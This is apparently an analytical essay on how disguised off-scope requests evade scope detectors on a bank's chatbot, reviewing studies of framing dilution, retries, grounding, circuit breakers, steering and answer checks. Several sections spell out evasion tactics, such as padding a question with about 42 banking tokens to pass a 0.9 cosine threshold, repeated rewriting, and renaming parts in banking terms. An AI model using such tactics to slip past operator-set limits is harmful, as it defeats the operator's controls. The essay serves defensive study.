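Off-scope requests can get past the scope detector on a bank's assistant because customers start asking for different things, as in tax season, or because someone disguises a request. There is a good argument, with five premises, that disguise is harder to stop, though each premise faces a serious objection. A random shift here means any change in the requests that happens without regard to the detector, such as a new season, a new language or a new habit of pasting in documents.

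### A person aims at the detector

A random shift moves scores in both directions. When users begin to write in slang, for example, the detector will score some off-scope requests as more in-scope and others as less. Someone rewriting a single off-scope request to get an answer keeps only the changes that help. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat adversarial inputs as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The words "mortgage application" are good evidence of a banking request only while nobody has a reason to add them to other requests.

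For pixels, one can calculate the advantage of aimed changes over random ones, which is about 44-fold for a linear score on a CIFAR image. Nobody has a comparable figure for text, and ordinary shifts alone can do a lot of damage. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1 8B had an AUROC of 99.6% on new examples from the same datasets, but 91.2% when Fomin tested on each dataset after training only on the others. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

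Harmless additions to a request can also mislead a detector. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave 6,795 harmful requests to five guardrails, which are language models that label requests as safe or unsafe. They then sent the same requests with five Wikipedia passages attached, as a system that looks up documents would. On average, the guardrails changed their label on 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong.

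Both studies concern malicious requests rather than off-topic ones, but they show that the argument can't assume random shifts are harmless. The premise implies only that a person can do at least as well as chance, because they can always keep a random change that happens to work. Experiments are needed to measure how much better they do.

The best-known experiment on rewriting, OffTopicEval, barely tests this premise, because the model that rewrote its questions did so without access to any refusals. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. A detector trained on OffTopicEval's rewritten questions might therefore catch most others of the same kind, but it would have more trouble with an attacker who reads each refusal and revises the question in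 response.

### No size limit, only a question to keep

Someone who perturbs an image has to stay within a budget such as 8/255, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real attackers face such a limit. One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers want to see the fight, so they will tolerate cropping, a large border or footage of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving perturbation, because the attacker must keep the content but may change anything else.

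*SCOOTER* (2025) sets out the usual conditions for image attacks that can make changes of any size. People must still give the altered image its original label, and someone who sees only that image must not notice the alteration. Rewriting a request is similar, except that the person who rewrites it also wants the answer, and so can judge whether the content has survived. The rewrite rarely has to look unaltered, because nobody reads the message before the assistant answers it.

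An evader still has to keep the request's content, and OffTopicEval's accuracy test showed that disguising a request leads to worse answers. An operator can also bring back a size limit by capping message length, although this would inconvenience customers who paste in a letter. How tight the cap must be depends on how the detector combines the parts of a message.

### Framing and request come apart

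If a detector has mostly learned what banking messages sound like, banking vocabulary added around the insulin question counts as evidence that the whole message is in scope.

A toy detector shows how quickly this can work. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of length 1, averages the vectors, and scores the message by the cosine between the average and a fixed scope direction. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Suppose the carried request has 20 tokens, all pointing in one direction at right angles to the scope direction, and the framing has $m$ tokens that all point exactly along the scope direction. Then

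$$\cos = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + 20^2}}.$$

| Framing tokens | Cosine with the scope direction | Cosine with the request's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 180 | 0.994 | 0.110 |

With 180 framing tokens, the message is almost indistinguishable from pure banking text, although it still contains all 20 tokens of the question. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, because an evader needs only 42 framing tokens to pass a threshold of 0.9 and 61 to pass 0.95. A length cap of 60 tokens would still allow 40 framing tokens, enough to score 0.894, so the cap would have to be very tight or the threshold very high.

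Real tokens vary more in direction than this. If the 20 off-scope tokens pointed in 20 different directions, all at right angles to one another, they would partly cancel in the average, and 15 framing tokens would give a cosine of 0.96. Imperfect framing would lower the cosine. If each framing token had a cosine of only 0.5 with the scope direction and its remaining component pointed in a scattered direction, 15 tokens would give 0.35, though 180 would still give 0.97. These details therefore matter for short framings but hardly affect long ones. A more serious simplification is treating each token's vector as fixed, because a modern language model adjusts every token's representation to its context.

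#### How closely real encoders behave like averages

Text encoders turn a passage into a single vector, called an embedding. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that this step is approximately a weighted average of the passage's parts. For $k$ parts of length 1 and equal weight, they prove that

$$C_{mean} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{pair}},$$

where $C_{pair}$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two parts, and $C_{mean}$ is the average distance from a part to the embedding. The more varied a passage is, the less its embedding resembles its parts.

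The theorem fits the toy detector but doesn't measure what an operator needs to know. When the framing grows from 15 tokens to 180, the distance from the carried request to the average rises from 0.20 to 0.89. $C_{mean}$ falls from 0.29 to 0.09 because nearly all the parts are now framing and lie close to the average, so its fall doesn't indicate less dilution here.

To test whether a real encoder follows the formula, Gao and colleagues encoded texts made by joining ten sentences from scientific abstracts. The sentences were consecutive in some texts, further apart in others and random in the rest. The distance between a text and its sentences rose with the variety of the sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. They also separated the effect of length from that of variety. Repeating one sentence ten times drew the embeddings of different texts together only a little, while adding nine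 random sentences drew them together about three times as much. Padding therefore draws embeddings together mainly because it differs from the question, and in-scope framing always differs from the question.

Gao and colleagues also searched the joined texts for the original sentences. A search nearly always found the repeated version, but it found the right mixed text only about 70% of the time with one added sentence, and less often with more. This probably overstates the loss, because the same sentence can appear in several mixed texts, and returning one of the others counted as a failure. The 70% success rate also means that the embedding often kept enough of a sentence to find it again. A detector that compares a message only with the scope direction doesn't use this remaining information, but a better detector might.

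She et al. provide evidence that language models acting as guardrails do not simply average their input. One attached passage had most of the effect, and further passages added little, so they conclude that length is probably not the main cause. However, the toy detector would also level off after one passage. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, or very roughly 200 tokens, which would bring a 20-token request to a cosine of 0.995 with the scope direction if the passage pointed along it. Under averaging, such near-total dilution should change almost every judgment on a harmful request, but the guardrails changed only about one in nine. Wikipedia text isn't written to look safe, which may explain part of the gap, but these models clearly do something better than averaging.

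#### Cues that come with the training data

Classifiers also rely on incidental cues when training doesn't require them to learn the real distinction. Fomin broke the language models' activations into interpretable features and checked how each feature's weight in the classifier changed when one dataset was left out of training. If the weight shrank sharply or changed sign, the feature had been useful mainly for recognising that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from its features 96.6% of the time. Since most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, recognising the source was often enough to get the label right. Several standard remedies, including adversarial training and reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

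Scope detectors can have the same fault. In one case, classifiers learned to refuse a few kinds of off-scope request but missed other kinds. Similarly, a developer who takes in-scope examples from customer chats and off-scope examples from an exam collection may end up with a detector that recognizes exam questions rather than off-scope requests in general.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes a study in which adding a fairly small number of legitimate words could get about half of the blocked spam through. To counter such attacks, *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier with no negative weights, so adding legitimate words can't reduce the suspicion of spam. This defence suits spam, which has typical words of its own. Off-scope requests can be about anything, so a scope detector has no similar list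 of suspicious words to count.

A stronger objection is that rewriting hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1. These models apparently detect the underlying request despite the framing. The premise is true of many detectors that operators use, but it doesn't hold in general.

### Unusual customers need room

Suppose a customer disputing a card payment pastes in 20 tokens from a restaurant receipt and adds 15 tokens about the charge. If the menu items point away from banking as much as the insulin question does, the toy detector gives her message a score of 0.6. An evader's message with 15 framing tokens gets the same score, so any threshold that would block it would also block hers.

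Like the toy example, the untrained similarity check that Chua and colleagues used as a baseline compares embeddings by cosine. Few of its refusals were wrong, but it missed more than half of the off-topic requests. Operators who want few wrongful refusals from such a detector have to let many off-topic requests through.

Lei and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an instructed model. When they added a reminder of the standing instructions after the user's message, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of rewritten requests rose from 37.32% to 93.81%, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 96.67% to 56.57%. A model that can tell the two apart doesn't have to make this trade-off. The same reminder raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of rewritten requests from 4.21% to 85.43%, while its acceptance of in-scope questions fell by little more than one percentage point.

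We can't infer much about unusual customers from either result. Lei and colleagues kept only in-scope questions on which every annotator agreed, so they probably dropped anything as odd as the restaurant receipt. A model that accepts nearly all of these clear questions may still reject many odd ones. Testing the premise properly would require in-scope requests that are hard to recognise.

An operator could treat a mixture of topics as a warning sign. Gao and colleagues define a measure called semantic shift, which multiplies the sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences by the average distance between all pairs. Suppose a message has nine identical banking sentences followed by an insulin question whose embedding is at right angles to theirs. The sum is 1 and the average is 0.2, so the semantic shift is 0.2, compared with 0 for ten identical banking sentences. A long disguise would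 therefore stand out, but so would a complaint letter with one sentence copied from a menu, which also gets 0.2. An operator could use the measure to pick out messages for a closer look, but refusing them all would lose honest customers. An evader could also lower the semantic shift by renaming parts of the question in banking terms.

### Retries are cheap

A person whose request fails can rewrite it and send it again. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

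$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a detector stops 95% of disguised requests, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Most people willing to spend perhaps half an hour on it would therefore get past the detector. Random shifts don't involve this kind of persistence. A customer with an honest off-scope question may rephrase it once or twice, but most will accept the refusal and go elsewhere.

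Real tries are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the detector. Some questions may be much harder to disguise than others. If half of them have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed only 44% of the time. Any variation of this kind lowers the success rate below the 64% expected from independent tries at 5%. But people also learn from refusals. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each try, 20 tries succeed 96% of the time. The open models that Lei and colleagues tested also became much more willing to answer rewritten requests after one had succeeded.

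Retries also leave a record, so the bank can limit them. Gilmer and colleagues include a query limit among the rules that a realistic attack study should specify. If the bank locked an account after three refusals, the evader's success rate would fall from 64% to 14%, unless new accounts were easy to open. The rule would also lock out some honest customers, depending on how often the detector refuses them by mistake. At a false refusal rate of 5%, about 7.5% of honest customers who send 20 messages would be locked out. At 1%, only about one in a thousand would. Counting refusals is therefore a practical defence only if the detector is already accurate on in-scope requests.

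### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Evidence for the argument comes from three different comparisons, and a result from one doesn't settle the others.

Karunanayake and colleagues class adversarial perturbations as a kind of covariate shift, distinguished by the attacker's intent, and place them closer to the training data than changes of style or domain. That order works for pixels, where attackers choose small changes, but an attacker who rewrites a request can also make very large changes. There is good evidence that directed changes to images do far more damage than random noise of the same size or larger, but the evidence for text is old and thin. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes a 2004 test in which adding random words got spam past the SpamBayes filter but not past CRM114. Adding common words chosen to evade filtering did even more harm to SpamBayes,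 but CRM114 still resisted them.

Rewriting text may take less effort than perturbing an image's pixels, because it needs only a text box, not access to the weights. But the two kinds of change have no common unit of size, and the detectors also differ, so nobody can say which is more powerful for its size.

OffTopicEval's main result compares direct questions with rewritten ones. The direct questions are unaltered, so the comparison shows that rewriting reduces refusals, but not that it reduces them more than a random shift would.

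The benchmark's translated questions come closer to filling that gap, since translation changes all of a question's wording without targeting the detector. Across the 12 open models, the average refusal rate for direct off-scope questions was 69.7% in English, 64.5% in Chinese and 69.6% in Hindi. After rewriting in English, it was 25.8%, so on average targeted rewriting reduced refusals far more than translation did. Translation still had a large effect on some models. Gemma-3 27B, for example, refused 94.22% of direct questions in English but only 50.47% in Chinese. Translation is also just one kind of shift, and these models were following instructions rather than working as separate topical classifiers.

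### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested random shifts and in-scope rewriting on the same topical classifier, so the evidence that rewriting is more effective is indirect. Yunis and colleagues came closest by testing the same scope detectors on kinds of off-scope task missing from training and then under several attacks. Some attacks put a conflicting instruction or a worked example into the user's message, one encoded the request, and another placed a complete in-scope exchange before the off-scope request. In the strongest attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote a request in response to the target's refusals.

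The probe, which averages a model's activations over the whole input, held up well against most of the attacks. When the scope was sentiment analysis, though, it did worse on unfamiliar kinds of task if an in-scope exchange came first, which fits the averaging example. Yet it was the best method against repeated rewriting, where one might have expected it to do poorly from dilution alone. That attack used only ten requests per dataset and two rounds of revision, so the result is little evidence of how the probe would fare against a patient attacker. Yunis and colleagues conclude that none of the methods came close to perfect.

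Fine-tuning may fail for another reason. Yunis and colleagues compared each model's internal states before and after training, and found that fine-tuning and preference training had changed only the states near the end of the input, whereas circuit breakers had changed them throughout. They suggest that changing only the states near the end leaves gaps for an attacker to exploit. Token order doesn't affect the toy detector, but the position of the off-scope question may matter a good deal in a fine-tuned model.

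A direct test would send one topical classifier a fixed set of off-scope questions, each in four versions: the plain question, a translated or misspelt version, the question beside ordinary banking text not written as a disguise, and a rewrite as long as the third version by someone who could see the refusals. If the last two got through equally often, the added vocabulary would explain the rewrite's success, and the evader's skill would add little.

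## Defences that look past the framing of a request

If banking vocabulary helps an off-scope question get past a detector, an operator can try to make the assistant judge the question without that vocabulary. Lei and colleagues tested a simple method for this, called query grounding. Software adds a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to restate the request in its minimal form, explain in one sentence whether it will answer, and then decide yes or no.

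They also tested policy grounding, the reminder described in the previous section. It tells the model to forget the message for a moment, focus on its standing instructions and then answer yes or no. The reminder does not repeat the instructions themselves.

The table shows how often each model refused rewritten requests and accepted in-scope questions in English, in per cent.

| Model | Rewritten refused, no grounding | Query grounding | Policy grounding | In-scope accepted, no grounding | Query grounding | Policy grounding |
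|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 15B | 27.75 | 75.10 | 80.03 | 95.14 | 90.76 | 84.38 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4.21 | 37.09 | 85.43 | 99.62 | 91.43 | 98.29 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 23.95 | 73.26 | 96.80 | 84.57 | 88.57 | 86.19 |
| Mistral 24B | 76.44 | 89.36 | 99.27 | 73.14 | 76.26 | 79.65 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 18.21 | 19.46 | 69.30 | 73.71 | 92.66 | 37.14 |
| GPT-5 | 63.35 | 74.52 | 73.36 | 99.05 | 98.40 | 98.19 |
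| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.32 | 70.56 | 93.81 | 96.67 | 81.93 | 56.57 |

For Qwen-3 30B, policy grounding stopped nearly all the rewritten requests and slightly raised acceptance of in-scope questions. For Gemma-3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it made the assistant much less useful. The effect also depends on the language. Policy grounding raised Mistral's acceptance of in-scope questions in English, but lowered it from 75.43% to 30.48% in Chinese and from 66.57% to 18.57% in Hindi.

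### Had the models recognised the carried question?

Phi-4 refused 75.10% of rewritten requests when it was instructed to restate them, so it could evidently identify the embedded question in most of them and recognize that it was off-scope. Without that instruction, it either didn't extract the question or didn't act on it.

Direct questions have no framing to remove, so restating them should change little. Yet query grounding raised Llama-3.3's refusals of direct questions from 69.73% to 96.54% and lowered Gemma's from 94.22% to 63.79%. The demand for an explicit yes-or-no decision, or the presence of more instructions after the message, must therefore have a large effect of its own. Lei and colleagues did not test that demand alone, so the gain from query grounding can't be credited to restating.

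If restating removed the framing completely, a model would refuse rewritten requests about as often as direct ones. Qwen came fairly close, refusing 73.26% of rewritten requests and 82.71% of direct ones, but Llama refused only 37.09% of rewritten requests. This is probably partly because the original message, with its story and its pressure not to refuse, is still in Llama's context when it responds. Llama's restatement may also keep some of the banking vocabulary.

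Policy grounding, which doesn't ask for a restatement, worked far better for Llama and hardly affected acceptance of in-scope questions. So Llama could distinguish most rewritten requests from ordinary banking questions. But it may have relied on the long story and the pressure, which the benchmark's in-scope questions lack, rather than recognising the exam question inside.

A test with disguised in-scope requests would settle this. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a similar test for safety filters, in which a language model rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious without changing what they ask for. For a bank, the equivalent would be a genuine question about a card payment inside a long story that seems unrelated to banking, and a model that refused it would be reacting to the story rather than the question.

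Lei and colleagues did not test either form of grounding against an attacker who knew about it. They used the same rewritten requests as in the main benchmark and did not revise them when a grounded model refused. An attacker who knew about query grounding could try to rename the parts of a question in banking terms, so that even its shortest form sounded like banking.

### Judging the restatement without the original

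A separate detector can score the restated request without the original story. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) does this for harmful requests. A language model writes five plainer versions of each message that keep the user's aims and add no new ones. Four other models then rate the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and SRD-GUARD averages the four ratings of each version.

If any version scores 6 or more, the detector blocks the message. If every version scores below 3, the message passes unchanged. Otherwise, the detector compares the original's score with the restatements' average. Suppose the original scores 2 and the restatements score 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5.5. Their average is 4.7, so removing the framing raised the apparent risk by 2.7. The detector then sends the riskiest restatement to the assistant with a warning, because the assistant is more likely to recognise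 and refuse a plainly harmful request.

Against three known attacks, this defence stopped 91.44% of attempts on an uncensored version of Llama-3 8B and all attempts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two systems refused 8% and 12% of harmless but sensitive requests, respectively, about two percentage points more than without the defence. But each message needs 24 ratings as well as the restatements. Wang and colleagues also assumed an attacker with no access to the safety mechanisms, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against someone who knew that it restated every request.

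The method would be harder to use for scope detection. Instructions for making a bomb are still dangerous without the story around them, but a percentage calculation is in scope only if it comes from a question about, say, a savings account. A detector would wrongly refuse a genuine question if the restatement dropped the savings account, and would let an evader through if the restatement kept an account the evader had invented. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no clear linguistic boundary separates genuine context from disguise.

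*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tells a judge model to disregard academic, fictional, historical and code-based framing before it decides. This is reasonable for a safety filter because a fictional setting rarely makes dangerous instructions harmless. A bank's scope detector can't disregard banking framing in the same way, because a request's connection to banking is what puts it in scope.

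#### Scoring each part

A detector could also split a message into sentences, score each one and refuse the message if any scores below the threshold. Padding would then stop working against the toy detector from the previous section, because the 20 insulin tokens, scored alone, have a cosine of 0 with the scope direction however much banking text surrounds them.

Scoring each sentence separately gives the detector more chances to wrongly reject a long message. If it wrongly rejects 1% of in-scope sentences, independently of one another, it will reject about 9.6% of legitimate ten-sentence letters. The customer who pastes in a restaurant receipt would be even more likely to be rejected, because almost every line of the receipt looks out of scope on its own. An attacker could evade the check by merging the question with its framing so that no sentence stood out. No published study seems to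 have tested this kind of scoring on scope detectors, with or without an attacker who knew of it.

### Changing the model's internal states

Defences that work on a model's internal activations may be less sensitive to how a request is worded. When Yunis and colleagues attacked their scoped versions of Mistral-7B, the models that relied on prompting or fine-tuning did poorly. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's activations on off-scope requests, resisted the attacks better, whether used alone or after fine-tuning.

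The ranking of the other methods depended on the permitted task. For sentiment analysis, the probe and the combination of fine-tuning and circuit breakers were strongest against most attacks. For summarising, the combination did best except under repeated rewriting, where preference training did better. For computing the result of a described function, circuit breakers alone were nearly perfect on unfamiliar request types, even after an in-scope exchange. The probe was also strong on that task, but across the study it tended to refuse too many in-scope requests.

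Encoding the request mostly produced generic greetings or invalid text, so the evader gained almost nothing. By the study's count of refusals, however, encoding got past every defence. Scoring replies by whether they contain refusal phrases treats these replies as successful attacks, which makes the defences seem worse than they are.

Yunis and colleagues' explanation is that circuit breakers change the model's states throughout the input, while fine-tuning changes them only near the end. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning loss covered only the reply, so training did little to change how the model represented the earlier text.

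The explanation is plausible but incomplete. On kinds of off-scope request that were missing from training, circuit breakers changed the model's states much less, though still more than fine-tuning did. The probe also held up well, even though it leaves the states unchanged. Both the probe and circuit breakers use the whole message, which may matter more than how much the model changes. The measurements came from ordinary requests, so they don't show what happened inside the models under attack.

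The repeated rewriting was a limited adaptive attack, but no attack exploited knowledge of how circuit breakers or the probe work. An attacker who knew that the probe averages activations, for example, might try much longer framings than the study used.

#### A small trial of steering

Lei and colleagues tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it processes a request. To find the vector, they ran 15 in-scope questions twice each, once under the assistant's normal policy and once under an inverted policy that told the model to refuse in-scope questions and answer off-scope ones. The vector is the sum of the differences between the two sets of activations at a chosen layer. In principle, adding it should push the model towards following its normal policy.

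They tried it on three models with two assistants, BankHelper and a medical scheduler. The figures are percentages.

| Model and assistant | Rewritten refused, before | Rewritten refused, steered | In-scope accepted, before | In-scope accepted, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, banking | 0.00 | 6.25 | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| Ministral 8B, medical | 0.00 | 39.06 | 77.14 | 64.71 |
| Phi-4 15B, banking | 66.13 | 73.77 | 94.29 | 94.29 |
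| Phi-4 15B, medical | 57.14 | 73.44 | 68.57 | 68.57 |
| Qwen-3 4B, banking | 24.19 | 45.16 | 97.14 | 91.43 |
| Qwen-3 4B, medical | 4.76 | 17.46 | 94.29 | 94.29 |

Refusals of rewritten requests rose in all six cases, but the paper's introduction says that steering provides little benefit, which seems appropriately cautious. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 64 rewritten requests and 35 in-scope questions per assistant. Lei and colleagues searched over half the model's layers and 13 strengths, then reported the best combination. If they chose it using the same questions they used to measure the results, the reported gains are probably too high.

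For Ministral, the best steering strength was negative, which means subtracting the vector that was supposed to strengthen the policy. The vector therefore didn't simply capture obedience to the policy in that model. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which most companies that rent a closed model don't have. The trial didn't test steering against an attacker who knew about it.

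### Training on disguised requests

Adversarial training for images worked better when developers perturbed the outliers as well as the in-distribution images. The equivalent for text would be to train a detector on out-of-scope questions rewritten to look in-scope. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of this training on scope detection.

Another experiment shows that training examples can make a model refuse fewer off-scope questions. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 questions, half of them in-scope, from ten assistants. They don't mention rewriting any of the off-scope ones. Gemma-3 27B's refusals of rewritten requests rose from 18.21% to 35.48%, but its refusals of direct off-scope questions fell from 94.22% to 53.58%. Qwen-3 4B's refusals fell from 59.57% to 2.91% on direct questions and from 9.10% to 6.40% on rewritten ones.

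The in-scope training answers may be part of the cause. Lei and colleagues generated them by asking each model the questions without standing instructions, so the models may have learned to answer as they would with no policy.

*UniGuard* (2026) offers a better way to build the training data, though it concerns harmful content. It has a language model turn each existing guardrail training example into a conversation of 5 to 12 turns, a record of an agent's actions, and a record of several agents working together. The guardrail then learns from the same content in several settings.

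A developer could also train a scope detector on off-scope questions, placing each one in several banking stories. In-scope questions would need to go into the same stories, or the detector could learn to refuse the stories themselves. For a fair test, someone who could read the detector's refusals would still need to write new disguises.

### Checking the answer as well

An attacker chooses the wording of the request but has less control over the answer. If a bank's assistant produces a working Python program, a second detector that checks answers can block it, however the request was framed.

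Some answers reveal too little about their topic. If a model answers a multiple-choice question about insulin with only the letter B, a detector that reads only the answer cannot identify the topic. It also needs the question, whose framing can then mislead it too.

*Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two checks for harmful content. One model assesses the intention behind the request and another assesses the harm in the answer, though each can read both texts. A third model questions their assessments over two rounds and decides whether to deliver the answer. This system raised false alarms on 6.2% of sensitive but legitimate requests, compared with 11.6% for a single model that reasons step by step.

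Unlike the other studies here, their study tested attackers who knew how the defence was organised. Attacks that disguised the intention succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 21.9% against the single model. Attacks aimed at the model that makes the final decision succeeded 8.9% of the time, compared with 24.1%. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time on average, so knowing the defence may have roughly doubled the attackers' success, though the tests may not be directly comparable.

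These attackers still could not see the verifier's hidden instructions or intermediate assessments, so they knew much less than the attacker with full access in the image experiments. A version built for scope detection would also have to judge relevance instead of harm. Its two checks might fail together more often, because an invented banking story can shape both the request and the wording of the answer.

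The extra models add delay and expense, and Thota and colleagues recommend the method for uncertain, high-risk or policy-sensitive cases. The check also happens after the answer is written, so it doesn't save the cost of generating it. When people use a restaurant's ordering assistant as a free coding tool, checking the answers would remove their reason to keep trying, but the company would still pay to generate each program it blocked.

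#### Answers that need a source

*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about university policy. The system checks each request before searching for documents, restricts the form of the answer, and then examines the draft. It corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones. It also requires citations in substantive answers.

That requirement could help with scope, because a university's policy documents contain no passage that supports an answer about the pancreas, however much the question resembles a policy query. To block such an answer, though, the system would have to check that the cited passage supports the draft, since a language model can attach an irrelevant citation. The requirement would also be less suitable for an assistant that has to calculate or give general explanations than for one that looks up rules.

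The strict checks sometimes refused valid questions because they contained words associated with off-scope subjects. To remedy this, the system searches for related in-scope material and offers the user rephrased questions to click on. This helps honest users ask a question the system will accept. It also shows an evader which wording the system accepts, although a suggestion based on university documents will probably no longer match what the evader wanted to ask. The system's description reports no test against an attacker who knew about its checks.

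### Judging a whole conversation

Once an open model has answered one rewritten request, it refuses far fewer of the next ones. Earlier answers can't influence a separate detector that reads only the latest message. But such a detector couldn't interpret a message such as "and the next one?", and an evader could get past it by spreading a question over several messages that each look acceptable.

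Reading the whole conversation solves that problem but can let earlier messages influence the decision again. Ten genuine banking questions before an off-scope one also act as framing, and a detector that averages the conversation will give the last question even less weight than it would have in a single long message. It seems better to use the history only to work out what the latest message means, and then to judge that meaning against the policy.

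Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that most guardrails wrongly treat safety as a property of single outputs. Their guardrails, which borrow from robotics, monitor the course of an interaction and intervene when it drifts towards an undesirable state. They applied the idea to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. These settings involve gradual drift more than deliberate evasion, so the work supports checking whole conversations but does not show that such checks would stop someone who knew about them.

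There is little direct evidence for scope detectors. Chua and colleagues describe multi-turn conversations as an unsolved problem for their off-topic detector, and Lei and colleagues report no test of grounding after a first success. Honest users also change the subject. A customer may ask about her savings, then her child's homework, then her savings again, and a detector that retained the homework question for too long would refuse her last question.

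### Limits on tools and permissions

All these defences will sometimes accept an off-scope request. The harm then depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write text, the bank loses some computing time and may be embarrassed. An agent that can issue refunds, search customer records or run code could do serious damage.

Operators often try to limit an agent by describing its permissions in its instructions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compares 12 agents under two kinds of instruction. One tells the agent it is trusted to work independently within its normal scope, and the other stresses permission boundaries and prohibited out-of-scope actions. Both rely on the model to respect the limits, so a rewritten request that gets past the scope instruction may also get past these.

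An enforced limit works differently because the surrounding software applies it. If the bank gives its assistant no function for transferring money, no story about an urgent audit can make the assistant transfer any. If the assistant needs access to accounts, the software can restrict it to the logged-in customer's account. Knowing these rules doesn't help an evader unless the software has a flaw or the rules are too loose. None of the studies discussed here measured how much enforced limits reduce the damage from false acceptances.

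Permissions have little effect on requests that need no tools. An assistant with no permissions can still answer the insulin question or write a Python program as text. Limiting reply length and the number of messages per account would make the assistant less useful as a free coding tool, but would also affect customers with long or complicated problems.

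## Whether a scope filter can be complete

Every defence described so far lets some off-scope requests through, and several researchers have tried to prove that no filter could catch them all. Their proofs concern different tasks and rest on different assumptions, and some assume that an operator has already defined exactly what is in scope. Such a definition is hard to write, even for a tutoring assistant restricted to history.

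Suppose a pupil reads that a measure of wheat in ancient Rome cost 8 coins in one year and 100 coins a century later, and asks the tutor for the average yearly price rise. The answer is $(100/8)^{1/100} - 1$, or about 2.6%. The question is about Roman history, but answering it takes a compound growth calculation, which the pupil may be planning to hand in to a maths teacher.

### Unclear policy and failed detection

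An instruction to answer only history questions doesn't settle whether the tutor should help with calculations that use historical figures. A school might allow all such calculations, allow only those that help explain an event, or refuse them altogether. Each policy is reasonable, and a filter can't determine which one the school wants by examining the request more closely. The school has to decide, ideally with its history teachers. Otherwise, the decision falls to whoever labels the training examples, or to the model.

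*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and points out that the set is well defined only once someone specifies it. Until then, nobody can properly count a filter's errors. If two teachers judge 100 borderline requests and disagree about 20, a filter that matches the first teacher perfectly has a 20% error rate when the second teacher marks it.

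A school can separate the two problems by asking several people who know the policy to judge the same requests independently. If they disagree, the policy needs more work. If they agree but the filter classifies the request differently, detection has failed. OffTopicEval mostly measures failed detection, since its annotators had to agree on every in-scope question.

A scope filter cannot apply some rules, however clearly the school writes them. If the school allowed the wheat calculation for a history lesson but not for maths homework, two pupils could send identical messages that need different answers.

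### Learning from familiar examples alone

Overlap of this kind is also the simplest reason OOD detection can fail in theory. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and its longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), study detectors that learn only from familiar inputs. Both papers call detection learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the number of examples grows, whatever the novel inputs are and however often they arrive.

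If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is novel, a detector's overall error rate is

$$R = (1-\pi)\,R_{in} + \pi\,R_{out},$$

where $R_{in}$ is its rate of false refusals and $R_{out}$ its rate of false acceptances. Suppose that one ambiguous message makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 20% of novel ones, and that the detector judges everything else correctly. If 10% of inputs are novel, accepting the message gives an error rate of 2% and refusing it gives 18%. If 90% are novel, the figures swap. Familiar examples contain no information about $\pi$, so a detector trained on them must treat the message the same way in both situations, and it will be far from the best rule in at least one.

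Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if any combination of familiar and novel inputs is possible. Learning can also fail when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, which may hold familiar inputs the developer hasn't seen or novel inputs nobody expected. For fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages with a length limit meet this condition, but the guarantee holds only as the number of examples grows without limit. Even 100 characters, each a letter or a space, allow about $10^{143}$ different messages.

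*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result for non-overlapping inputs but also found conditions under which detection works. If every novel input lies more than a fixed distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever falls within that distance of a training example and refuse the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false refusals become rare as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data have helpful properties like this separation.

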